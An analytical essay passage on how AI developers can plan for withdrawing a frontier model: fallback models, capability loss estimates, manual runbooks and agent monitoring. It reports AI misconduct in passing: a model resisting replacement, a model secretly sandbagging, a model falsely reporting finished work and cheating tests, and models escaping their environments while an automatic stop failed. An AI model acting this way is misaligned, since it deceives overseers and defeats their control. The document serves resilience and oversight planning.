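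The fallback model also needs enough serving capacity for the extra work. IsDown lists elevated errors on Opus 4.8 just over an hour after Anthropic announced the June suspension, and Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) records another 42 minutes of them on 17 June. Users arriving from Fable may have caused these errors, but the timing is weak evidence for that because Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) describes a similar fault on 6 June, before Fable 5 launched. A company can test whether the fallback model has enough capacity by sending it the company's normal peak traffic in advance.

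A legal order may cover the fallback model too. The June directive named both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so neither could have replaced the other. Opus 4.8 would have worked as a fallback.

The fallback model's independence from the withdrawn model is harder to measure. A company can list what the two models share, including training data, training methods and the systems that graded their answers. It can also run the fallback through reconstructions of the incidents that led to the withdrawal, as OpenAI did with its long-running model. If the fallback fails in the same way, the company should look for a different fallback. If it passes, it may still share faults that those incidents did not reveal.

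### Is an older model safer?

The term "trusted model" comes from AI control, a field that studies how to use AI safely even when some models may be trying to cause harm. A company has some reason to treat its older models as trusted. A weaker model is less able to plan a harmful act over many steps and hide it, and there has been more time to find an older model's faults. The case of OpenAI's long-running model is consistent with this, since earlier models did not have the same fault.

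But models do not reliably become less safe with each generation. Anthropic found a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, such as deception or cooperation with misuse, and described it as similar to the level in Opus 4.8. By that measure, moving from Mythos to Opus does not improve safety. The result comes from the company's own automated tests, and two models with similar totals may misbehave in different ways, but it does not support a general preference for the older model. Neither do the tests in which Claude Opus 4 misbehaved to avoid replacement and its predecessors also argued for their continued existence.

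Two models from one company may also share the cause of a fault. If a flawed grading system rewarded the new model for hiding its mistakes and also graded its predecessor, both may have learned to hide them. The older model may do so less often only because it is less skilled.

An older model can have weaker safeguards too. Opus 4.6, for example, has no classifiers that block cyberattack requests. This matters less when the users are the developer's own staff rather than the public, but it still makes it easier for an employee, or someone with a stolen account, to misuse the model.

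An older model may reduce the risk of deliberate sabotage but increase the risk of accidents, because a weaker model will probably make more mistakes, such as deleting the wrong files when it misunderstands a codebase. That trade is worth making if the agent has narrow permissions and people can undo what it does, but not if the agent keeps the frontier model's access, which the company granted to a more reliable model.

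### Models from outside the company

A rival's model offers more independence, and perhaps no loss of capability. Of the tasks that Fable did alone on Agents' Last Exam, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% and Fable passed 22.8%. The main obstacle is confidentiality. An agent has to read internal code, experimental results and error logs to do useful work, and a frontier developer would be sending these to a direct competitor. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable and Mythos models for 30 days, though it promises not to train on this data and to log any staff access. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations of Fable because that policy would have exposed its private questions, and a developer has more to lose from exposing its training code.

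The rival may also refuse work the developer needs done. Anthropic's commercial terms restrict the use of its models to help build competing ones, and Fable's classifiers block a narrow set of tasks in frontier model development, including work on distributed training infrastructure. *Claude Fable 5*, a personal blog post by drkpxl, recounts that Fable at first gave deliberately weaker help with such requests without telling the user, and that Anthropic made the restriction visible after researchers objected. A company that relied on Fable for this work could have gotten worse research results without knowing why.

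A company also cannot safely adopt an outside model for the first time during an incident. Hudson points out that before a bank can even test a new model on internal data, it must assess the supplier's security, agree how the supplier will handle data and set up access controls. A frontier developer has similar secrets to protect, so it would need to complete these steps before an incident. Even then, the supplier could raise its prices or withdraw the model.

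An open-weight model avoids most of these problems. Its publisher releases the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so a company can run it on its own servers. The company's code stays on those servers, and no supplier can switch the model off. The company has to provide the processors and adapt its harness to a model from a different family. The model might also inherit some of Claude's faults if it was trained on Claude's outputs. Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts to train competing models this way.

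For most work, the withdrawn model's predecessor is probably the best first choice, since staff know it and their tools already fit it reasonably well. An open-weight model is a sensible backup if an order or a fault affects the company's whole family of models. A rival's model suits work the company is willing to publish, such as fixes to open-source software.

### Stored weights and running services

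A company can use an older model as a fallback only if it still has it. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Including internal models matters because a developer may rely on a model it never released. Anthropic's reasons included research on past models, users' attachment to them and the possibility that models have interests of their own. It did not present the archive as an operational backup, and it set no deadline for bringing a stored model back into use.

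To run a model from stored weights, a developer needs suitable processors, serving software that still supports the model, a harness that matches its tool formats, and monitoring set up for its behaviour. Processors may be the hardest to find at short notice, since other work will already be using them. If the weights have been in storage for a year, newer serving software may no longer run them correctly.

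Anthropic says it retires old models because the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available rise roughly in line with the number it serves. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the one exception, a model that Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026 but kept available to paying users and, on request, through the API. Anthropic made no such promise for other models. Sonnet 4.5 is due to retire from the API on 30 November 2026. Opus 4.8 loses its faster mode the same day, and any agent that requests that mode afterward will get an error.

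A developer can keep running a model internally after retiring it from public sale. But once no customers use the model, nobody outside the company pays for the processors or reports its faults. A company that needs a fallback within hours has to keep at least one older model running at its own expense. It can store the rest and restore them only when a withdrawal lasts long enough to justify the work.

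## How much capability does a weaker model preserve?

An older model that a developer has kept running can take over short tasks with little loss, but the loss grows as tasks get longer. The most useful measure for estimating this loss is the 50% time horizon, the length of tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the measure.

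### Why task length matters

To find a model's horizon, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve that predicts success from task length. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* specifies that the fit uses the logarithm of the length, so each doubling of a task has the same effect on the odds of success. In symbols, the chance *p* of completing a task of length *t* is

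*p*(*t*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*β*·log₂(*h*/*t*)))

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the logarithm is zero and the chance is 50%.

Two points on the curve are enough to find its slope, *β*. On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take people 27 minutes and a 50% chance of completing those that take 4 hours 49 minutes. Between those two lengths, task time doubles about 3.4 times and the odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1, so *β* is about 0.4.

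Suppose a company withdraws a model with a horizon of 720 minutes and falls back on one with a horizon of 320 minutes. These are roughly METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5. With a slope of 0.4 for both, the formula gives these results:

| Work | Withdrawn model succeeds | Fallback model succeeds | Share of successes preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 15-minute task | 90% | 85% | 95% |
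| One two-hour task | 74% | 64% | 86% |
| One eight-hour task | 56% | 44% | 79% |
| Five two-hour tasks that must all succeed | 22% | 11% | 48% |

The table is only an illustration, because the two horizons are not strictly comparable and the slope comes from one model on the older tasks. The 320-minute figure for Opus 4.5 dates from before METR corrected a mistake in its method in March 2026, and the 720-minute figure dates from after. If the corrected figure for Opus 4.5 were a fifth lower, its success rate on two-hour tasks would be 61%. A steeper slope would raise the fallback model's estimated success on short tasks and lower it on eight-hour ones.

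The last row assumes that the five tasks succeed or fail independently. Tasks within one project are often related, since a model that handles a codebase in one task will probably handle it in the next. If all five always succeeded or failed together, the chances of completing all five would be the same as for a single task, 74% and 64%. But an unnoticed mistake in one task can also cause the next to fail, which would lower the chances.

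METR's results for GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, suggest that running a weaker model several times would recover less of the lost capability than expected. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, three attempts would complete 88% of the tasks at least once. If only the mixed third behaves that way, three attempts would complete about 63%. The company would also need a way to recognise which attempt had worked.

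An older fallback model preserves less capability. The 2025 paper found that the horizons of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. A withdrawn model with a 12-hour horizon would complete 74% of two-hour tasks. A fallback model one year older would complete 59% if horizons doubled every seven months, or 46% if they doubled every four.

Real work is probably harder for both models than these figures imply. METR's tasks are self-contained, with success criteria that software can check, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. It also compares the models with people new to a project. An engineer who knows the codebase may finish a two-hour METR task much sooner, so a job that takes that engineer two hours may correspond to a longer METR task, where the gap between the models is wider.

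METR's time horizon cannot show the gap between today's strongest models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A developer that withdraws a model newer than Mythos Preview needs another way to compare it with the weaker model.

### Gaps between current models

One alternative is an index that combines many benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability on a single scale, so it can rate a model tested on only some of the benchmarks. Anthropic computes its own version, the AECI, which includes internal benchmarks and is not directly comparable with Epoch's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes an index built from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks.

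In *Claude Opus 5*, his review of that model's system card, Mowshowitz judges Opus 5 to be modestly weaker overall than Fable 5, although it scored slightly higher on the AECI (162.1 against 161). A company that withdrew Fable 5 and moved its work to Opus 5 could therefore lose capability even though the index shows no loss. Mowshowitz also judges Opus 5 unable to string together software exploits as Mythos 5 can, a weakness that the combined score does not show. Anthropic had deliberately avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks. The index is also least precise for the strongest models, because most available benchmarks are too easy for them.

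A fallback model of a given age may now be further behind than it used to be. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports on eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data. METR estimates that AECI scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If so, a six-month-old model is about as far behind on the index as a year-old one used to be. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on analysis choices, and is 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

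The gap between a frontier model and a weaker one depends on the work. Anthropic released its newest pair of Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, in November 2026, seven weeks after Opus 5.5. The pair share one underlying model. On the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% and Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, according to Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched*. Opus 5.5 therefore preserves about 93% of Fable 5.2's score.

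Security work shows a larger difference. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on an Anthropic test with 1,829 known vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards disabled, found 81.3%. Mythos 5.2 therefore missed about 190 vulnerabilities and Opus 5.5 missed about 340, an increase that may matter more to a security team than the 8.3-point drop in the detection rate.

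The gap may be wider in research. Before Anthropic released Mythos Preview, outside testers gave it an unpublished machine learning problem. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and test what Mythos Preview found. This was a single problem, and the testers thought its fast, clear feedback made it unusually suitable for AI.

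Part of the capability gap between two models can come from the harness. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to make low-level code run as fast as possible. With the standard harness, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup and Mythos Preview achieved a 399-fold speedup. With an experimental harness, Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold. These are best results, which luck can inflate, and Opus 4.5 had scored higher than Opus 4.6 on the standard version of the test. Even so, a company that tunes its harness only for its newest model may be giving up performance that its fallback model could deliver.

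These comparisons are also limited because a developer's staff may use a better model than any the public can test. The Indian Express reports that METR studied several unreleased Anthropic models, the newest of which finished training in September or October. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, identifies Mythos 5.2 as a variant of the second newest, though he considers the two reasonably close in capability. If Anthropic had to withdraw the newest model, public scores for Mythos 5.2 would describe the fallback model.

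### From staff output to research progress

Surveys of staff suggest a much larger loss than benchmarks do. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees with access to the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, the estimate for Mythos 5 was about half that. If these estimates are right, an employee who went back to Mythos 5 would lose about half their output but still produce about six times as much as they would without AI.

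Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because staff put little effort into them. The two polls also took place at different times, so some of the increase may come from better tools or more practice.

It is also unclear what respondents mean by their answers. In an earlier Anthropic survey, the average answer for Mythos Preview was about 4x. Taken literally, this means Anthropic would do just as well without AI if its technical staff did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers that very unlikely.

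People report smaller gains from AI when asked about the value of their work rather than its speed. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. By these estimates, returning to the tools of a year earlier would reduce the value of their work by about a third. Comparing current tools with older ones is closer to a model withdrawal than comparing them with no AI, although this comparison relies on people's memory of how they worked a year before.

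Output records don't depend on people's memory, but interpreting them requires assumptions. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from the eightfold rise in code merged at Anthropic that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output. This assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be. He presents this as his own opinion, and some colleagues disagree.

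An experiment would be more convincing, but AI use is now so common that it is hard to run one. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) describes a METR trial that compared software developers' work with and without AI. More and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too small. A frontier AI company could partly avoid this problem by randomly assigning staff to its newest model or the previous one. Nobody would have to work without AI, and the result would measure how much productivity the company would lose by falling back to the older model.

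Research progress also increases by less than staff output does. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic explains that computing power limits progress too, since researchers have to test promising ideas at scale. It estimated that a fourfold gain in staff productivity made overall progress less than twice as fast, and that doubling the pace would take a gain roughly ten times larger.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a weaker model would slow progress. If the pace of progress rises as a fixed power of staff output, and doubling the pace takes a 40-fold gain in output, the exponent is about 0.19. A fourfold gain would then make progress about 1.3 times as fast, and a 12-fold gain about 1.6 times. If a withdrawal halved staff output, from 12 times the no-AI level to six, progress would slow by about 12%.

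That result depends on weak survey data and on an estimate Anthropic made in April. It also applies only to research over months, where computing power can keep experiments going. When a cluster breaks, the delay depends on how quickly someone finds the fault.

Anthropic's later system cards are consistent with a modest effect on progress. In early September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 said the model was well below the company's human researchers. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported that internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development that the company could attribute to AI. Doubling the pace of progress by automating research is one way AI can cross a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy.

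METR's November report weakens that finding but doesn't clearly overturn it. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the overall pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. That is just short of a doubling, but the true figure could be well above one.

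People who have read the same evidence disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks it has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes only that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic decided in November that Mythos 5.2 did not trigger the full threshold. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that AI is speeding up the company's research but finds it hard to say exactly how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Outsiders cannot easily settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

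For a withdrawal, the exact threshold matters less than what METR's estimate compares. Staff already had AI models in the baseline period, so the estimate doesn't measure the difference between working with AI and working without it. It also doesn't isolate the contribution of one model, because several successive models helped produce the acceleration. A company that lost only the newest model would keep the others and probably much of the faster pace.

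These measures can therefore all be right: a weaker model can match its successor on short tasks, fail more often on long ones and leave its users feeling half as productive, while the company's research slows by perhaps an eighth. A company planning its operations should give most weight to the results on long tasks, because those determine which jobs will stop. The pace of progress is more useful for forecasting how long the company's next model will be delayed.

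### What benchmarks miss

In a company, someone has to spend time finding each failed task, and benchmark scores don't measure that time. In the worked example above, the fallback model produces about 60% more failures per success than the withdrawn one, whatever the length of the task. To get 100 good results from two-hour tasks, reviewers would have to check about 157 attempts instead of 136. For eight-hour tasks, they would have to check about 226 instead of 179. Human review was already a bottleneck at Anthropic, so output could fall by more than the success rates alone imply.

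Reviewers also miss some failures. If they miss one in ten, about 3.4% of the two-hour work they accept from the withdrawn model is faulty, compared with about 5.4% from the fallback model. The company may find these errors only after it restores the withdrawn model.

Automated tests catch only some errors. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes a test in which models had to make every page in a web app load faster. Opus 5.5 succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts. Opus 5 made smaller improvements that also changed how the app behaved. A check that measured only loading times would have recorded a modest success for Opus 5 and missed the changes in behavior. METR has similarly found that agents' results drop substantially when it judges the whole piece of work instead of relying on an automatic score.

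A stronger model's work also needs checking. Mythos Preview once mistook a training run's target for its progress so far and reported that the unfinished run had finished. In another session it reran identical code to get a lucky measurement and recorded the result as a new best. It also cheated on two of Anthropic's research tests in ways the company had not seen in those tests before, in one case by training on the answers used for grading. A weaker model may make more unintentional mistakes but be less able to exploit a flawed test. Staff reviewing its work should expect different kinds of errors as well as more of them.

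Average scores also don't show which tasks only the withdrawn model could do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the new model helped its engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible software migrations". An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other frontier model it tried missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 found. Anthropic, which sells the model, published both claims. If they are accurate, running the fallback model more often would not replace this work.

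Difficult tasks are likely to make up a larger share of the withdrawn model's work than of any benchmark. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* finds Fable 5.2 no better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes and recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks. Anthropic likewise advises customers to use Opus 5.5 by default. If a developer's own staff follow that advice, they already use Opus for easy work, so withdrawing Fable shifts to Opus the tasks it is least likely to complete. For the same reason, blended scores for Fable with an Opus fallback are a poor guide to how much capability would remain after a withdrawal.

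A company can find these tasks in advance by giving its fallback model a sample of the frontier model's recent work and recording what the fallback repeatedly fails to finish. For each kind of task it fails, the company can decide whether the work can wait, whether another developer's model could do it, or whether people would have to do it, assuming they still have the skill.

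## Which systems must people be able to run by hand?

A developer needs a way for people to run the few functions that can neither wait nor move to a weaker model. Most of its agents' work can do one or the other, and the developer can't keep people ready to do all of it. To find these few functions, it can ask how soon harm would follow if a function stopped and what could take the model's place.

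### Sorting functions by urgency and substitute

*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) proposes a similar method for British financial firms. It sorts each AI system by how important it is to a service and how easily the firm could do without it. A system is "substitutable" if the firm could adopt another model within an acceptable time, "degradable" if the service could revert to something simpler, such as a manual process or fixed rules, and "irreducible" if there is no workable fallback. Irreducible systems in important services need the most attention, and Shelby advises firms to redesign them until a fallback exists.

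For a frontier developer, how soon an outage would cause harm is a more useful measure than a system's general importance. Research is among a developer's most important work, but a week without experiments usually causes little lasting damage. If nobody can revoke a stolen credential for an hour, the damage may be great.

The company first lists its functions, meaning results that someone relies on, such as customers getting answers. For each function, staff estimate how long it could stop on a bad day before harm began. They then name a substitute that works without the withdrawn model and measure how long it takes to start. The substitute counts only if it is ready before the harm begins. An older model that takes two days to restore from storage is a reasonable substitute for experiments but useless for security monitoring.

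Staff should also trace what each function depends on, because a system is at least as urgent as anything that relies on it. New code can usually wait for days. But if a faulty release cuts off service to customers and engineers need the deployment system to roll it back, that system is as urgent as the service itself.

Each function then gets a minimum service level. Shelby argues that for AI this level must cover correctness as well as availability, because a degraded model still returns answers on time and in the expected format. For example, a security monitor running on a weaker model may look healthy on every dashboard while missing more attacks.

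*Author's illustration. The times are rough estimates, not any developer's figures.*

| Function | Time until harm | Substitute for the withdrawn model | Minimum service level | Fallback mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Customer-facing inference** | Minutes | Older models, served by conventional automation | Existing customers get sound answers from one older model, within rate limits | Fallback model; human-operable path for rollbacks and routing |
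| **Security monitoring** | Minutes to hours | Fixed detection rules, a weaker model, human analysts | A person sees every top-priority alert and can stop the activity within 30 minutes | Human-operable path; stop any agents nobody can monitor |
| **Identity and access** | Minutes | Conventional automation | Named staff can log in and revoke any credential | Human-operable path |
| **Training-run supervision** | Hours; minutes if the model in training has tools | Fixed alarms, on-call engineers | Runs save their progress regularly, and a person can pause any of them | Runbook for pausing; continue only the runs staff can watch |
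| **Code deployment** | Minutes to hours for rollbacks and security fixes; days for the rest | Human reviewers, deployment scripts | Staff can roll back a release within an hour and ship a security fix the same day | Human-operable path for urgent changes; freeze for the rest |
| **Experiments** | Weeks | A weaker model, or waiting | Staff keep the data and results they already have | Fallback model; postpone what it can't do |

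If a company can build only one of these paths at first, it should start with identity and access, because staff have to log in before they can do anything else.

The estimate for training runs is the least certain. An unwatched run without tools mostly wastes computing power, but a model with tools could break out of its environment, as OpenAI's models did in July. In both cases, people only need to be able to stop the run. That takes far less skill than finding out why a run keeps crashing, so the ability is fairly easy to maintain. Customer-facing inference is harder because stopping it would itself harm customers.

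People don't match the agents' volume of work in any of these functions. At Anthropic, agents outnumber employees by more than five to one. People can decide which model receives customers' requests, but they can't answer the requests themselves. A minimum service level therefore has to be low enough for the available staff to maintain.

### Recovery tools that fail with the system

A company may plan to recover by hand and then find that its recovery tools depend on the system that has failed. This happened to Facebook (now Meta) on 4 October 2021, when its services went down worldwide for six to seven hours. Facebook (2021) published its own account the next day.

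Engineers doing routine maintenance on the backbone, the private network that connects the company's data centres, ran a command to assess its capacity. The command disconnected the whole backbone. An audit tool should have blocked it but had a bug. The failure then spread to the company's DNS servers, which translate web names into numerical addresses. These servers stop announcing their location to the internet when they can't reach the data centres, because that normally means their connection is faulty. With the backbone down, they all stopped announcing their location at once, so nobody could reach them even though they were still running.

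Facebook's engineers couldn't reach the data centres over the network. Their out-of-band access, a separate route for managing equipment when the main network fails, was also down, and the loss of DNS had broken many of the internal tools they normally used to investigate. The company had to send people to the buildings. Security measures then slowed them down, because the data centres are hard to enter and the routers inside are hard to modify even by hand.

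Once the backbone was working, staff couldn't switch everything on at once. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden surge in traffic could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. They increased the load gradually, as they had practised in "storm" drills, in which the company deliberately takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. This part of the recovery went well, but Facebook had never held a drill in which it lost the whole backbone.

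An AI developer can create the same kind of dependence with a model. If an automated code reviewer like Anthropic's ran on the withdrawn model and its approval were compulsory, engineers couldn't merge any code changes, including one to remove the requirement. Tools that search logs or answer questions about internal documentation can also fail just when staff need them.

Requiring human approval doesn't solve this problem, because a person who only approves a model's proposals will have nothing to approve once the model is gone. Lee (2026), in *Google's Gemini SRE Playbook*, gives an example of such a workflow, summarising an account by two Google engineers of an incident handled with Gemini, Google's own model, from the first alert to the final report. A person approves every change to live systems. The incident was simulated and Lee's summary appears on a software vendor's site, so it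 is weak evidence of Google's normal practice.

### What a human-operable path needs

Staff first need a way to log in. Microsoft advises organisations that use its identity service to keep two or more emergency accounts for when normal administrator accounts don't work, such as during an outage at the identity provider. An AI developer should also ensure that no agent can read, change or revoke the credentials for these accounts. An agent that replaces old passwords could lock everyone out by mistake, and an agent under suspicion may already have copied the credentials. Using physical security keys stored in a safe avoids both problems.

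Emergency accounts are also a risk because anyone who gets into one can change almost anything, so each use should alert several people. Facebook concluded that better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare outage. A frontier developer has good reason to make the same choice, since it has model weights to protect and agents that have broken out of their environments. But it should measure how long emergency access takes. If staff need four hours to open the safe and reach the right building, that is too slow for any function whose failure causes harm within minutes.

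Staff must be able to reach consoles and documentation when the main network, the company chat and the normal login system are down. A second network helps only if it doesn't share equipment, DNS or login servers with the first. Documentation is easier to protect, because staff can keep printed runbooks and phone numbers and store a recent copy of the technical documents on a few laptops.

Hidden calls to the withdrawn model are harder to find. Searching the code for the model's name can miss them, because a script may ask a routing service for "the default model" instead. The developer's paging or log service may also run on the withdrawn model if the company that supplies it is one of the developer's customers. The most reliable check is to block the model and try to complete the runbook. Google's *Emergency Response* describes engineers finding hidden dependencies this way, by deliberately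 breaking the company's own systems.

The path also needs named people with time to use it. Google notes that many organisations give incident response to employees who have other jobs, and that a dedicated team makes it easier to keep responders available, trained and equipped with the right access. Sharing staff is especially risky during a withdrawal, because the engineers who would respond are also covering for the missing agents. Google's *Incident Response* recommends a clear line of command, defined roles, a running record of what people have tried, and declaring incidents early. A developer could name a person in charge and a deputy for each shift, and let either of them stop a system without asking anyone.

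Shelby makes the strongest case for this preparation, arguing that a fallback that is "documented but not resourced is not a control". Firms often name human oversight as their protection against AI failure. Shelby accepts this only if the human fallback has staff who can still do the work without the AI and who practise often enough. Otherwise, Shelby calls the fallback "fictional" and says the firm should class the system as irreducible, regardless of what is in its records.

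In one of Shelby's examples, a bank uses an AI assistant to answer customers but keeps a contact centre that could handle all the calls. The bank loses this fallback when it shrinks the contact centre to save money. In another example, a bank replaces its fixed rules for monitoring transactions with a machine learning model and then scraps the rules. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it deleted its old detection rules once a model took over security monitoring.

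Shelby argues for this claim but gives no data on how often unpractised fallbacks fail. Facebook's outage fits the claim fairly well, since the restart that staff had practised went smoothly, but they had not practised losing the backbone and were badly prepared for it. However, physical security caused some of the delay, and a drill would not have removed that part. An unpractised runbook is also better than none, because it lists the right systems and the order in which to restart them. Shelby's rule is most useful when a company is deciding how much work to hand to agents. The company should then count only the fallbacks that people have recently used.

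### A runbook for rolling back a release

*Operational Runbooks*, an online reference for operations teams, recommends that every runbook state what should trigger it and what access and tools it requires, and list unambiguous, numbered steps. The example below follows that structure and covers a new release of the software or model that answers customers' requests.

*Author's illustration. A real runbook would use the company's own thresholds and system names.*

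**Roll back a faulty inference release**

This applies if errors or wrong answers increase after a release and stay high for ten minutes, even if the cause is unknown.

You need two people, an emergency account, a console on the management network, and the printed list of recent good releases.

1. Phone the incident line. Agree who gives the commands and who writes down each step and its time.
2. Block all new releases. Revoke the credentials of any agent that can deploy code.
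3. Choose the newest good release on the list. Check that it does not include a withdrawn model and that its files are still on the servers. If it fails either check, choose the next one.
4. Send 1% of requests to the old release. Ask it the ten saved test questions and compare its answers with the printed ones.
5. If the answers are right and errors are normal, raise the share to 10%, then 50%, then 100%. Wait five minutes after each increase.
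6. If errors increase, return to the previous share and phone the serving lead.
7. If customers still have no service after 30 minutes, send all requests to the standby model.
8. Keep the faulty release and its logs. Leave new releases blocked until the person in charge lifts the block.

The runbook leaves out diagnosis because finding the cause can take hours and a rollback works without it. Leaving it out also keeps the runbook short enough for two tired people to follow at three in the morning. The gradual increase in step 5 adds about 15 minutes but guards against the kind of surge that worried Facebook.

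In step 3, engineers check whether the last good release contains the model the company has just withdrawn, which they might not think to do under pressure. If a government ordered the withdrawal, a routine rollback to a release containing that model could put the company in breach of the order.

The test questions in step 4 catch releases that respond quickly but give bad answers. Each question needs a single correct answer, as a calculation has, because a language model may word the same answer differently each time. A person can then compare the results by eye, without another model to grade them.

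### When the withdrawn model also monitors other agents

Some developers use one model to monitor others. AI News reports that OpenAI has used GPT-5.4 to monitor its internal agents, rating the severity of each interaction within 30 minutes of its end and alerting the company's safety and security teams to anything suspicious. If a company withdraws the monitoring model, the other agents keep working but nobody receives alerts about them, which looks the same as if nothing had gone wrong.

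If the company can choose when to withdraw the monitor, it should pause the agents first. It can then restart as many as its remaining monitors and staff can watch. People alone can't watch many. If each agent produces an hourly record that takes a person three minutes to read, one person could cover 20 agents. The 30,000 agents that Anthropic runs at once would then need 1,500 people at any given moment, more than a quarter of its staff.

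A weaker model could take over as monitor, but it may miss actions that a stronger agent has disguised. It is better suited to monitoring agents that run on models no more capable than itself. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers, so a fallback plan that reserves capacity only for the agents will not reserve enough.

OpenAI's monitoring has several stages, which could make it easier to keep part of it running. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If OpenAI withdrew the model that the investigators run on, the detectors could still flag activity and people could investigate the most serious cases. But a detector normally has to be built for one particular model, so a fallback model would need its own before the withdrawal.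 OpenAI also expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. Its security teams would then depend more on models, and it would be more important that they could work without one.

If the company withdraws the monitor for misbehaviour, it can't trust the monitor's earlier decisions. Staff should recheck the most consequential agent actions that the monitor approved, starting with those of agents that ran on the same model, because a monitor may fail to flag a bad action caused by a fault it shares with the agent.

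### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In August, OpenAI announced a rule for responding to alerts about agents that still have a monitor. OpenAI aims for its system to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If the system finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are "expected to pause the activity".

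Fortune (2026) describes the pause as automatic, but OpenAI's August text leaves it to people. The difference may reflect a change in the system. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that its monitoring of customers' use of Astra stops suspicious activity automatically and resembles the company's internal monitoring.

OpenAI's incident on 20 September, in which a model in training reached an outside chatbot, shows why it matters who is responsible for stopping a run. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the monitor raised an alert about 15 minutes after the model made contact and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the run was expected to stop automatically but did not, and staff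 were confused about whether it should have stopped. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

If this alert had the highest priority, the 30-minute rule required a pause about 45 minutes after the first contact, and the stop came about two hours late. OpenAI found that its monitor had not given all such cases the expected severity, so the rule may not have applied. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) says in its headline that the company's "kill switch failed", which describes the automatic stop. People could stop the run throughout, and confusion over whether to stop it probably caused much of the delay.

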